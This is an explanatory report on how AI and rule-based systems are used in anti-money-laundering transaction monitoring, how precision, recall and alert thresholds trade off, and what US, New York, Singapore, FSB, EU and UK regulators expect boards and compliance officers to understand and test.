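# Overseeing and testing AI in anti-money-laundering compliance

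## What AI does in anti-money-laundering work, and who answers for it

Money laundering is making criminal money seem to come from a lawful source. Someone who sells drugs for cash or defrauds a pensioner cannot easily spend the proceeds without raising suspicion. So the money enters the financial system in small or disguised amounts, moves through a string of accounts and companies, and comes out looking like a loan, a property sale or a restaurant's takings. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) describes how these chains often run across several banks in distant jurisdictions. Each bank sees only the transactions that pass through it.

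Governments rely on financial firms to spot laundered money. Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require firms to check who their customers are, screen their payments and report anything suspicious to the authorities. Large banks cannot screen payments by hand. For decades, banks used software with fixed rules, and many now also use AI, which finds more complicated patterns but is harder to inspect. The directors and compliance staff who are responsible for this work usually cannot explain how the AI systems reach their results.

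American law shows what governments typically require. The Bank Secrecy Act dates from 1970 and covers banks, casinos, money transmitters, securities brokers, insurers, dealers in precious metals and several other businesses. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the act, describes how these duties grew in the background to a proposed rule (FinCEN, 2026). In 1992 Congress let the Treasury set minimum standards for AML programmes, with four parts: internal policies and controls, a designated compliance officer, continuing staff training, and an independent audit function to test the programme. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made these programmes compulsory. FinCEN later added duties to know the customer, which practitioners sometimes call the fifth pillar.

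### From a payment to a report

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) divides the work into four stages. Apart from the names of the institutions, the same description would fit a bank in London or New York. First, the firm records transactions. Second, its monitoring system screens them and raises alerts, which staff sort. Third, staff escalate serious cases to the compliance function, which reports them to the state's financial intelligence unit if they meet the standard. Fourth, the intelligence unit passes useful information to the police and other agencies.

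An alert only flags activity for someone to review. The analyst who opens it reads the account's history, compares the payments with what the bank knows about the customer's job or business, and checks who is on the other side of them. In Nahimana and Gaba's example of a useful alert, an account's hourly transaction rate rises sixfold, and within thirty minutes the money goes to seven new recipients. If the analyst finds an innocent reason, they close the alert with a note on file. If not, the alert becomes a case, and the compliance officer or a delegate decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The legal test is suspicion, so the bank does not have to prove a crime, and it often never learns whether there was one.

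Most of this labour goes on alerts that lead nowhere. Banks review thousands of alerts a week, mainly to clear away the false ones, according to *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation*. Nahimana and Gaba treat the volume of alerts as a basic design choice because a monitoring system that produces more alerts than the investigators can read is unusable, however well it detects laundering.

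### Four kinds of system

The oldest systems use fixed rules. They raise an alert whenever payment and customer details match a written condition, such as three cash deposits just under the reporting limit within ten days. Supervisors are comfortable with rules, and rules remain the default, because anyone who can read a rule can say exactly why it raised an alert. But many honest customers match the rules, and a launderer who guesses a rule's limit can stay below it.

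Supervised models learn from past cases. Their builders take old accounts, mark which ones led to a report, and describe each account by a list of measurements. In Nahimana and Gaba's study, these include the number and total value of payments over the last hour, day and week, the balance of money in against money out, the number of different counterparties, and whether the activity happens at night. Training adjusts the model until its scores separate the marked accounts from the rest. The model then uses the same measurements to give each current customer a risk score. The review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) cites a 2020 study in which a supervised model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. That 80% is a share of the cases that somebody had already identified, because laundering that nobody noticed is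 marked as innocent in the training data.

Anomaly and network detection can work without labelled examples. An anomaly detector takes in the same kind of measurements and scores how unusual an account is. One common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate an account from all the others. The fewer it takes, the more unusual the account. An unusual account may be innocent, and a launderer who imitates an ordinary shop will not stand out. Network methods take in a map of who paid whom and return accounts or groups whose links form a suspicious pattern. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) targets smurfing, in which a large sum is split into many small payments sent through intermediaries. On artificial data, its network scores combined with decision trees gave alerts that were right about 70% of the time for all but one of the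 planted patterns, while more than half the alerts from two older methods were false. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international AML standards, notes that some banks and some state intelligence units have used machine learning to find anomalies in transaction data.

Triage agents, the newest kind of system, take over after the other systems have finished. They receive an alert and access to the bank's records, and return a decision or a recommendation, usually with a written account of the case. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), defines an agentic system as one that receives a goal, breaks it into smaller tasks, uses tools such as databases and language models, and revises its approach based on intermediate results. *CyberAId* (2026) describes a design for payment firms in which several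 agents share the work. Some analyse behaviour and look for shell accounts, others replay suspicious flows of money in a simulated copy of the system so that analysts can study them safely, and another writes the SAR and the documents for auditors.

How much such a system may decide alone varies considerably. Arun Maheshwari, who heads model risk control for legal and compliance at a large US bank, wrote in *Compliance Week* that banks use language models to summarise alerts and draft reports for human review, and avoid letting them decide high-risk matters unsupervised. An agent with authority to close alerts differs from a drafting assistant because a person may never see an alert it wrongly closes.

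Specialists can trace some of these systems from end to end and others only in part. A rule is fully traceable, and so is a small logistic regression, a supervised model that multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Many banks prefer gradient boosting, which sums the output of hundreds of small decision trees. An engineer can print every tree and reproduce every score, but nobody can hold the whole sum in mind or state it as a reason. Neural networks, including those that read transaction sequences or payment networks, are even harder to trace. Nahimana and Gaba judge sequence and network models harder to defend to supervisors than tree models with explanation tools attached. Even the companies that trained the large language models inside triage agents cannot fully trace how a given input led to a given answer. The bank can trace even less, since it generally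 rents a model that it did not build.

Few banks use only one kind of system. Maheshwari describes machine learning added to existing rules, with the rules kept as a backstop. Nahimana and Gaba likewise report that banks first used machine learning to rank the alerts their rules raised, and began using it to generate alerts only later, in mature programmes.

### Precision, recall and threshold

A supervised model or an anomaly detector gives every customer a score, and somebody has to set the threshold at which a score becomes an alert. Precision and recall describe the results at any given threshold. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be worth reporting, and recall is the share of all the laundering passing through the firm that the system flags.

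A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers in a given month, and 1,000 of them are laundering money. The system raises one alert on each of 10,000 customers, and 400 of those alerts are correct.

| Invented bank, one month | Laundering | Not laundering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| No alert | 600 | 989,400 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 400 out of 10,000, or 4%. Recall is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. The system misses 600 launderers.

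The bank can measure the 4% because its analysts work through the alerts and somebody counts each month how many led to a report (assuming, for simplicity, that the analysts judge every alert correctly). It has no way to measure the 40%, because nobody examined the accounts of the other 990,000 customers and the figure of 1,000 launderers was made up for the example. A real bank has the top row of the table and the grand total, but not the split in the second row.

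A precision of 4% is low partly because laundering is rare. Only one customer in a thousand at the invented bank is a launderer, so a customer with an alert is forty times as likely to be one as a customer picked at random. Rarity also makes overall accuracy useless as a measure, because a system that never raised an alert would catch no launderers but still be right about 99.9% of customers.

Writers also use "false positive" to measure two different things, the share of alerts that are false and the share of honest customers who are wrongly flagged. In the same month at the invented bank, 96% of alerts are false, but the system wrongly flags just under 1% of honest customers (9,600 out of 999,000). *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) cites false positives below 3% for a combined model, against more than 95% for rules. This comparison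 means very little if the two figures have different denominators.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the invented bank raises it and gets 4,000 alerts, of which 300 are right, precision rises from 4% to 7.5% and analysts have 60% fewer alerts to read. But recall drops to 30%, and 100 more launderers go unflagged. A management report that shows only what the bank can observe would include the improvements but not the drop in recall.

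Nahimana and Gaba's results show how much laundering a model can miss when its threshold is set for very high precision. They used artificial data in which about one transaction in a thousand was laundering. Over a test period of 1.43 million transactions, their best single model raised 72 alerts, 64 of them correct. If laundering was as common in that period as in the data overall, the period contained about 1,400 laundering transactions, and the model caught fewer than one in twenty. They could check the model's performance because whoever generates artificial data knows which transactions are criminal.

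Banks often use models on top of rules. A model that only ranks the alerts the rules have raised can save analysts a great deal of time by putting the best ones first, but it cannot find a launderer the rules missed, so the rules still limit the bank's recall.

### How common AI and false alerts are

The best recent figure for AML comes from CCAF, which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those that answered the question, 52% were using AI for AML and customer identity checks (24% had fully deployed it and 28% were piloting or developing it). This may overstate the industry's use of AI because the figure combines transaction monitoring with identity checks, the firms volunteered and reported their own use, and more than half were financial technology companies. Chartis Research, a commercial analyst firm, found a similar rate of full deployment among banks,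 with over 20% having fully deployed AI in AML transaction monitoring.

Figures for finance as a whole are higher and easier to misread. The European Banking Authority's factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks were deploying some form of AI. It lists detecting laundering patterns among the uses but gives no separate share for it. In Britain, 86% of firms responding to a survey published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in October 2026 used AI. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

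That 2% is less reassuring than it looks, because 46% of firms in the same survey had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and an agent that closes low-risk alerts under a written policy would fit that description. Official encouragement also points towards more use. The US Treasury's *GENIUS Act Illicit Finance Innovation Congressional Report March 2026* (2026), which deals with crime involving digital assets, presents support for responsible use of new tools, including AI, as a way to make the AML regime more effective.

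Nahimana and Gaba write that false-alert rates for rule-based systems are frequently reported to exceed 90–95%, and *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* gives more than 95%. These are rough industry numbers that scholars repeat from one another, and few banks publish the counts behind them. They do not hold everywhere. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system for finding money mules, people whose accounts carry criminal money for others, in which a language model writes an explanation of each alert for the analysts. At that firm, 61% of alerts from the older rules were already useful, and the new system raised this to 89%. The trial lasted one month with three analysts, and the result covers only precision, so it does not show how many mules either system missed.

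### Who answers for it

Responsibility inside a firm falls on five groups, and they need different things from the system.

At the top, the board of directors sets how much risk the firm will accept and pays for the staff and software. In July 2024 FinCEN proposed that the board, or an equivalent body, should approve and oversee the AML programme at every type of covered firm. Few directors will discuss an alert threshold, but the budget they set largely determines it. If an alert takes half an hour to review (also an invented figure), the invented bank's 10,000 alerts need 5,000 hours a month, or about 33 full-time analysts, and 4,800 of those hours go on false alerts. A board that pays for only fifteen analysts has in effect chosen a higher threshold and lower recall.

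The compliance officer is the named person who runs the programme from day to day. In Britain the title is money laundering reporting officer. The officer answers for the reports the firm files and those it should have filed, and must explain the programme to supervisors. Officers usually come from law, banking or investigation, and rarely from statistics.

The model's builders choose the data, the measurements and the method. They know the system best but also have the most reason to think well of it. They may be the bank's own data scientists, but they often work for a supplier. DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the British survey and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. About a third of respondents named limited transparency into external systems as a constraint on using them.

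Validators are specialists, independent of the builders, who check whether the model is sound and works as intended, ideally both before and after it goes live. Maheshwari reports that many banks now extend their existing model validation to AI and name an owner for each model so that there is someone to take problems to. Internal auditors examine the whole programme, including whether the validators did their work and whether anyone acted on their findings. American law has listed independent testing of this kind since 1992, though it also lets a firm hire an outside party to do it.

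Opinion is less settled on who should answer when an AI system fails. CCAF found that 38% of regulators place primary responsibility on the regulated firm, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI suppliers agree. Firms and suppliers most often prefer to decide case by case. The US AML statute leaves less room for that. Each covered firm must maintain its own programme. Regardless of who wrote the software, the duty to establish, maintain and enforce that programme stays with people in the United States who are accessible to the Treasury and the firm's supervisors.

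## What supervisors expect boards and compliance officers to understand

Every AML regime holds somebody accountable for the programme, but few specify clearly what that person has to know. Supervisors can ask for understanding, so that somebody at the bank can explain what a monitoring model measures, what it assumes and where it tends to fail. They can ask for evidence of performance, such as test results. Or they can ask only for a named person to penalise if the programme is bad. A bank can meet one of these demands and fail the others. It may have excellent test results for a neural network that none of its staff can explain, or a director may sign for an AML programme without knowing what a threshold is.

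### The American guidance of 2011 and 2021

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance on models that American banks used for the next fifteen years. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The guidance covered all models, from loan pricing to transaction monitoring, and defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates.

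SR 11-7 called for a good deal of understanding, mostly from specialists. Validators had to judge whether a model's design suited its purpose, which the agencies called conceptual soundness. They also had to check that the model kept working after launch and compare its output with actual outcomes. The agencies expected banks to review each model at least once a year. All of this depended on effective challenge, which meant critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

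Directors had a lighter role. The board and senior management set the bank-wide approach to model risk, and the board had to keep that risk within limits it had accepted. It could delegate the work but remained ultimately responsible. Directors had to make sure that competent people at the bank understood how a model reached its scores, but they didn't have to understand it themselves.

SR 11-7 never had the force of law, and the agencies repeated this in an April 2021 statement specifically on AML systems. They told banks that they could apply some or all of its 2011 principles to AML, that some simple monitoring tools were not models, and that the agencies did not expect them to run duplicate processes to satisfy both the guidance and the AML rules.

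On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance and withdrew the 2021 statement. The bulletin announcing the change, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the handbook that OCC examiners had used to inspect models.

### What replaced it

The Federal Reserve issued the new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with the OCC and the FDIC. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, however, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank whose untested model misses reportable activity can therefore still be in serious trouble under the Bank Secrecy Act, though not for ignoring the guidance.

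The guidance has a narrow scope. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with unusually complex models may also find it relevant. They exclude rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, and they exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". For example, if a bank with $50 billion in assets uses fixed rules to raise alerts, a gradient-boosting model to score customers, and a triage agent to close the alerts that look harmless, the guidance covers only the gradient-boosting model.

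The agencies refer banks to their own risk management and governance practices for everything left out. This is awkward for AML because the omissions include both the rules that raise alerts and the agent that can close those alerts before anyone reads them.

For the models it does cover, SR 26-2 keeps much of the earlier guidance, including effective challenge and its three elements. Banks should match their effort to a model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and the stakes of the decisions it informs. The agencies regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier, so an AML model would rank high. People who use a model need to understand its limitations clearly. Banks that buy a model should learn about its design, development data and performance, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

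The agencies also accept a less complete theoretical understanding of some models. Validators still examine conceptual soundness, but the agencies write that for these models, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than assessing the theory. A bank can thus support a boosting model partly with evidence of how it behaves when nobody can fully explain why it works.

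Another part of the guidance that fits AML poorly is the expectation that validators compare a model's output with real-world outcomes. A lender can do this because it eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but a bank seldom learns whether a customer was laundering money. The agencies also define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, yet a missed launderer mainly hurts people outside the bank and may cost the bank nothing unless a supervisor finds out.

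FinCEN, too, has suggested that model risk guidance may be "ill-fitted" to illicit finance, in the AML programme rule it proposed on 10 April 2026, a week before SR 26-2 appeared. That is at least as good a reason to create a separate AML standard, built around the fact that the most important errors are invisible, as it is for a bank to do less validation. The proposal, which also covers how firms should direct their resources, was open for comment until 9 June 2026.

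The federal model guidance no longer mentions the board. SR 26-2 calls for clear roles and "well-defined accountability", but leaves each bank to decide who holds those roles. The bank regulators' older AML rules require directors to approve the written AML programme, but a director can do so without learning anything about the models it uses.

The OCC wrote in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk management "in the near future," with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

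### New York's yearly certificate

Unlike the federal guidance, Part 504 of New York's financial services regulations is binding. It took effect in 2017 and applies to banks chartered or licensed by the state, including branches of foreign banks, and to check cashers and money transmitters. By 15 April each year, the board or a senior officer must certify to the Department of Financial Services that the firm's transaction monitoring and sanctions screening comply with the rule.

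The certificate covers a list of specific requirements. The firm must test its monitoring from end to end, before and after launch, including how data reach the system, the logic of the detection scenarios, model validation and the output. It must document its assumptions and thresholds and keep analysing whether they still make sense. It must identify every source of relevant data and check that the data are accurate and complete. The regulation covers both manual and automated monitoring, so a New York bank with $20 billion in assets whose monitoring uses only fixed rules has to do all this, although SR 26-2 would largely not apply to it.

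The signer declares only that they have reviewed the necessary documents, taken all necessary steps to confirm compliance, and found that, to the best of their knowledge, the programme complies. The documents may come from employees or outside vendors. An early draft in 2015 included a warning of criminal penalties for a false certificate, but the department dropped that wording from the final rule. A director who relies on a well-written summary can sign honestly while understanding little. Still, the yearly deadline gives directors a reason to ask for the tests and the staff who run them a reason to have results ready. Part 504 does not require an estimate of how much laundering the system misses.

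### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore's guidelines on AI risk have a broader scope than Washington's. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued the final version on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, so they cover a triage agent at a small payment company.

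*MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that boards and senior managers are to oversee AI risks effectively, with clear accountabilities, and to set the firm's risk appetite, frameworks and policies. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms must also manage risks throughout an AI system's life and risks from outside suppliers. The duties on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability start a year later, so directors will be answerable for AI oversight before the detailed controls are required.

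Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* reports that MAS's November 2025 draft would require high-impact models to have explanations that people could understand. Staff overseeing AI, including a compliance officer who supervises a triage agent, would need real authority and technical understanding, and would have to guard against automation bias. High-risk systems would undergo independent validation, and firms would test whether a system performed worse for particular groups.

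The industry supported the aim of the guidelines but objected to the work they would require. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms in Asia, told MAS that it strongly supported responsible adoption. The law firm Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* described the draft as less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, but detailed enough that firms would probably need major compliance projects. To help firms, MAS published a handbook with case studies in March 2026, developed with a consortium of 24 firms. The final guidelines also let each firm decide how best to meet them based on the nature and scale of its AI use.

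MAS guidelines are not law, and breaching them is not an offence, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses how risky the firm is. The American agencies have said in writing that they will not criticize a bank for disregarding SR 26-2 alone. Regulators in the two countries also responded differently to how quickly agents are changing. The Americans left agents out of their guidance and promised to ask questions, whereas MAS included them. Tan reports that MAS will consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

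### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has tried to describe good practice for everyone. It consulted on a draft in June 2026 and published the final version in October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) presents the final version as a framework for strengthening governance. The draft, FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offers firms a "menu" and states explicitly that it is not meant to set an international standard.

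Four of the draft's twelve practices concern the whole organisation. The board and senior management set the approach to AI and oversee it, and the firm writes policies, assigns responsibilities and keeps building the skills it needs. Six more cover the life cycle of a particular use of AI: assessing how much is at stake, selecting the system, governing its data, dealing with limits on how well it can be explained, testing its performance and arranging human oversight. The last two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers.

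The practice on explainability is the most relevant to AML. The FSB asks firms to understand how explainable different types of AI are and, where appropriate and feasible, to adopt a more explainable type or "consider compensating controls". A bank may therefore use a neural network for payment networks if it makes up for the missing explanation, for example with closer testing. The FSB also wants human oversight to suit a system's autonomy, complexity and explainability, so an agent that closes alerts would need more oversight than a model that sorts them.

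The law firm Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) concludes that the FSB's twelve practices, though voluntary, consolidate what major regulators already expect and are likely to influence supervision. A bank that operates in Singapore, London and New York may find it cheaper to adopt them everywhere than to run three separate regimes.

### The European Union: human intervention and an explanation for the customer

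The EU's new AML Regulation, adopted in 2024, applies from 10 July 2027. Unlike most AML laws, it deals directly with firms' use of automation or AI to make decisions. Article 76 permits this on three conditions. The system may use only data from the firm's customer checks under the regulation. Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure they are accurate and appropriate. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except where a suspicious activity report is concerned.

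Article 76 requires a person to be involved in decisions to take on, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to raise or lower the level of checks on a customer. It does not list closing an alert. If a triage agent wrongly decides that an alert is harmless and leaves the customer's risk rating unchanged, the wording would not obviously require a person to be involved, even though this is how laundering goes undetected and the launderer has no reason to complain. The clause mainly protects honest customers from being wrongly flagged by an automated system.

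The explanation is for the customer and concerns the decision. A bank could tell a shopkeeper that it closed an account because cash deposits far exceeded the shop's declared turnover, even if it couldn't say how the model weighed those figures. The regulation also requires each firm to make one member of its management body responsible for AML compliance and to have a compliance officer for the daily work, but it sets no test of whether either of them understands the AI.

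The EU AI Act of 2024 adds less than many compliance departments feared. Its strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and the people who oversee those systems must be able to understand their capacities and limitations. The high-risk list includes systems that score people's creditworthiness, with an exception for those used to detect financial fraud, and does not mention banks' transaction monitoring. The act may therefore require a bank to have overseers who understand the model it uses to assess mortgage applicants, but it does not require this for the model it uses to detect money laundering.

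One general duty in the act did apply to AML staff. As adopted, the act required every firm using AI to take measures to give the people who operate it a sufficient level of AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission itself to encourage such training.

### Britain: a named person and a board that knows the limits

Under Britain's senior managers regime, the regulator must approve the individual who serves as money laundering reporting officer in most larger firms. If a firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager by showing that they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones such as these.

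The regime does not explicitly require the officer to understand a model, but the "reasonable steps" standard indirectly requires some understanding. An officer who never asked how a triage agent was tested, or what kinds of alert it closes, would have a poor defence if it had closed the wrong ones for a year. However, the officer learns what was reasonable only when a regulator reviews a failure.

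The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, has been much more specific for some banks. Its model risk principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. They cover all the models such a bank uses to make business decisions, including AML models. The bank must make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework, and independent validators must review the models. Directors should challenge the output of the most material models and understand what those models can and cannot do, the conditions in which they perform acceptably, and what would happen if they performed badly.

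The authority also asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts to complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, even if they do not count as models. A large set of monitoring rules could well qualify, whereas SR 26-2 excludes most such rules.

### How the demands compare

| Text | Force | Understanding | Evidence of performance | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011 to April 2026) | Guidance | Validators in depth; directors ensure it exists | Yes, with yearly review | Board, ultimately |
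| SR 26-2 | Guidance, with no criticism for ignoring it | Users know a model's limits; validators know more | Yes, but not for agents or most rules | Each bank decides |
| New York Part 504 | Binding | Written assumptions and thresholds | Yes, before and after launch | Board or senior officer, who signs yearly |
| Singapore guidelines | Supervisory expectation | Technical understanding for overseers (in the draft) | Yes, with life-cycle controls from 2028 | Board and senior management |
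| FSB practices | Voluntary | More explainable AI where feasible, or other controls | Yes, in proportion to risk | Board and senior management |
| EU AML Regulation | Binding from July 2027 | Explanation of a decision for the customer | No specific test for AI | Named member of management |
| UK senior managers regime | Binding | Implied by "reasonable steps" | Implied by "reasonable steps" | Named senior manager |
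| UK model risk principles | Supervisory expectation for some banks | Directors know the limits of the most material models | Yes, with independent validation | Named senior manager |

None of these authorities expects a director or a compliance officer to follow a model's calculations. The British principles come closest to setting a standard for directors, and even they cover only limits and consequences. The authorities most often ask for evidence of performance, but they define it loosely. No text in the table sets a minimum recall or tells a bank how to estimate it. A bank could meet most of these expectations with figures on precision, system reliability and data quality without knowing how many launderers it misses.

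### Strict rules or light ones

One argument for strict rules is that the bank pays its analysts, while the victims of fraud and other crimes bear most of the harm when it misses a launderer. The invented bank's own reports showed the saving from a higher threshold but not the extra launderers it missed. A bank in that position has little commercial reason to look for them. Competition does not give it one either, since customers cannot compare banks by recall, so the pressure to look has to come from supervisors.

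Strict rules also strengthen a validator's position inside the bank. A validator who wants to delay a model's launch has to argue with the people who built it and the executives who have budgeted for the savings. Under SR 11-7, the validator could warn them that an examiner might ask about the missing tests, but under SR 26-2 the executives can reply that the guidance is optional.

The case for light rules is that heavy ones can cause delay and misdirect work. If a new model needs months of validation and the old monitoring rules need hardly any, a bank will keep the old rules for longer, even if they are worse. The FSB warns that a firm which does not adopt AI may be less able to manage risks such as fraud. Better Markets, a campaign group that usually wants tougher financial regulation, commended the FSB for saying so in its response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial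 Intelligence (AI)*. Vague expectations can also misdirect work. When FinCEN asked in 2020 how to make AML programmes more effective, commenters complained that unclear or inconsistent demands from examiners made it hard to decide where to put resources.

A bank's size also matters, because a community bank that rents its monitoring system cannot examine the software's internal workings, and a full validation might cost more than the system. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman: Low-risk AI usage should get lighter regulatory touch*, reports a July speech in which she stressed innovation in banking, including with AI. It is reasonable to treat a tool that summarises a customer's file more lightly than one that decides whether anyone reads the file.

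Strict regimes tend to favour holding compliance officers personally liable, but an officer who could lose their career over a model they cannot explain has good reason to stay with rules they can explain and to file a report whenever in doubt. This protects the officer, but the police may receive more useless reports without getting any more useful ones.

These objections are strongest against rules that require a particular kind of explanation or a fixed amount of paperwork, and much weaker against a requirement for evidence. A bank can have experienced analysts rework a random sample of the alerts its triage agent closed, which takes the same few days whichever language model the agent uses. The rapid change in agents is therefore a fair reason not to prescribe a form of explanation, but it does not justify leaving agents out of the American guidance altogether. Supervisors could have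 asked for that sample in April without knowing how the software would change.

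## How much a board and a compliance officer need to know

Supervisors mostly don't specify what directors and compliance officers should know about a monitoring model, so it helps to distinguish knowing how the model works internally from knowing how it behaves.

### Mechanism and behaviour

Someone who knows the mechanism understands how the model turns an account's measurements into a score, whether with fixed weights or hundreds of small decision trees. Given enough time, this person could calculate a customer's score by hand and say how it would change if the customer made twice as many transfers at night.

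Someone can know how a model behaves without being able to calculate its scores. This means knowing what the model is for, what data it receives, which kinds of laundering it tends to miss, how often it flags legitimate activity or misses laundering, and what happens when it breaks down. For example, they might know that it learned from reports the bank filed between 2021 and 2024, that 96% of its alerts are false, and that the bank keeps using the previous day's scores if the nightly data feed stops.

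People often know how a model is built without knowing what is affecting its alerts, or the reverse. A data scientist may be able to print every tree in the model but not know that the bank's payment app stopped sending it location data in March. A compliance officer may know about the missing data and how it changed the alerts without ever having seen a tree.

A compliance officer should read the whole list of measurements a model uses. The list is part of the mechanism, but a layperson can read it, and it reveals some blind spots without any testing. For example, if none of the measurements describes the goods being shipped, the model cannot detect that an invoice overprices them.

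### The case for relying on a tested record

People routinely oversee work they could not do themselves. Hospital governors cannot operate on patients and airline directors could not design a jet engine, so they rely on death rates, incident reports, inspections and the judgement of qualified staff.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a philosophical defence of this kind of reliance. They discuss computer simulations, which scientists trust although nobody can check every step. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, in which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything in it that bears on whether to believe the result. They take this to mean that the person either cannot access the steps or cannot check them all in the time available. Opacity is "essential" when no human could access and check them all,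 and they accept that most computational science is essentially opaque.

Durán and Formanek argue that people can have good reason to believe a simulation's result without checking every step, if a reliable process produced it. If people had to check every step, they would have no right to believe most simulations. Durán and Formanek call their view computational reliabilism, and it adapts an older philosophical view about beliefs in general. The evidence of reliability can come from outside the calculation, and they name four sources: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

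All four have counterparts in transaction monitoring. Testers can check that the software meets its specification and gives the right answer on known cases. They can also make small changes to the inputs and see whether the scores change sharply. The bank can compile the model's track record, and experienced investigators can judge whether the flagged behaviour makes sense as laundering. Durán and Formanek think much of their argument extends to other uses of computers, if the right methods for establishing reliability are in place.

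Their definition also makes opacity relative to a person, so a model can be opaque to a director and much less so to a validator. Some opacity can also be removed. Durán and Formanek discuss Julian Newman, who argues that opacity is a symptom of poor software practice and that well-built software does not have it. They reply that good engineering deliberately hides detail. In a bank, some opacity comes from the size of a boosting model, which is hard to avoid, and some comes from missing documentation or a supplier's secrecy, which are choices. A compliance officer should not accept "it's a neural network" as an excuse for either of those choices.

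Medicine has long relied on tested records. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century because they could see that patients improved, even though they didn't know how it worked. It is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. A bank runs a similar risk when it relies on a monitoring rule that is easy to read but has never been tested.

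Some writers on medical AI suggest that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against them in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. In an earlier draft of the paper, they argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. The same could happen in a bank, where an accurate alert does little good if the analyst distrusts it and closes it in two minutes. This is a good reason to give analysts explanations they can use, but it does not show that directors need to understand how the system works.

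A case from pneumonia care is more troubling for anyone who relies on test results alone. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, yet rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have discharged patients in danger.

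An AML model that learned from a bank's past reports can wrongly treat the kinds of customer that analysts rarely examined as safe. Its test results will look good because the test data contain the same gap. A compliance officer doesn't need to follow any arithmetic to spot this problem, but does need to ask where the training outcomes came from.

### What a drug trial has that a bank lacks

Banks learn less about outcomes than medical researchers do. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who receives the drug, then follow both the patients who received it and those who didn't. A bank mostly follows up the customers its system flagged, and even then it usually has an analyst's opinion rather than a court's finding. Launderers also change their methods when banks close their accounts, so evidence that a system works goes out of date faster than evidence that a drug works.

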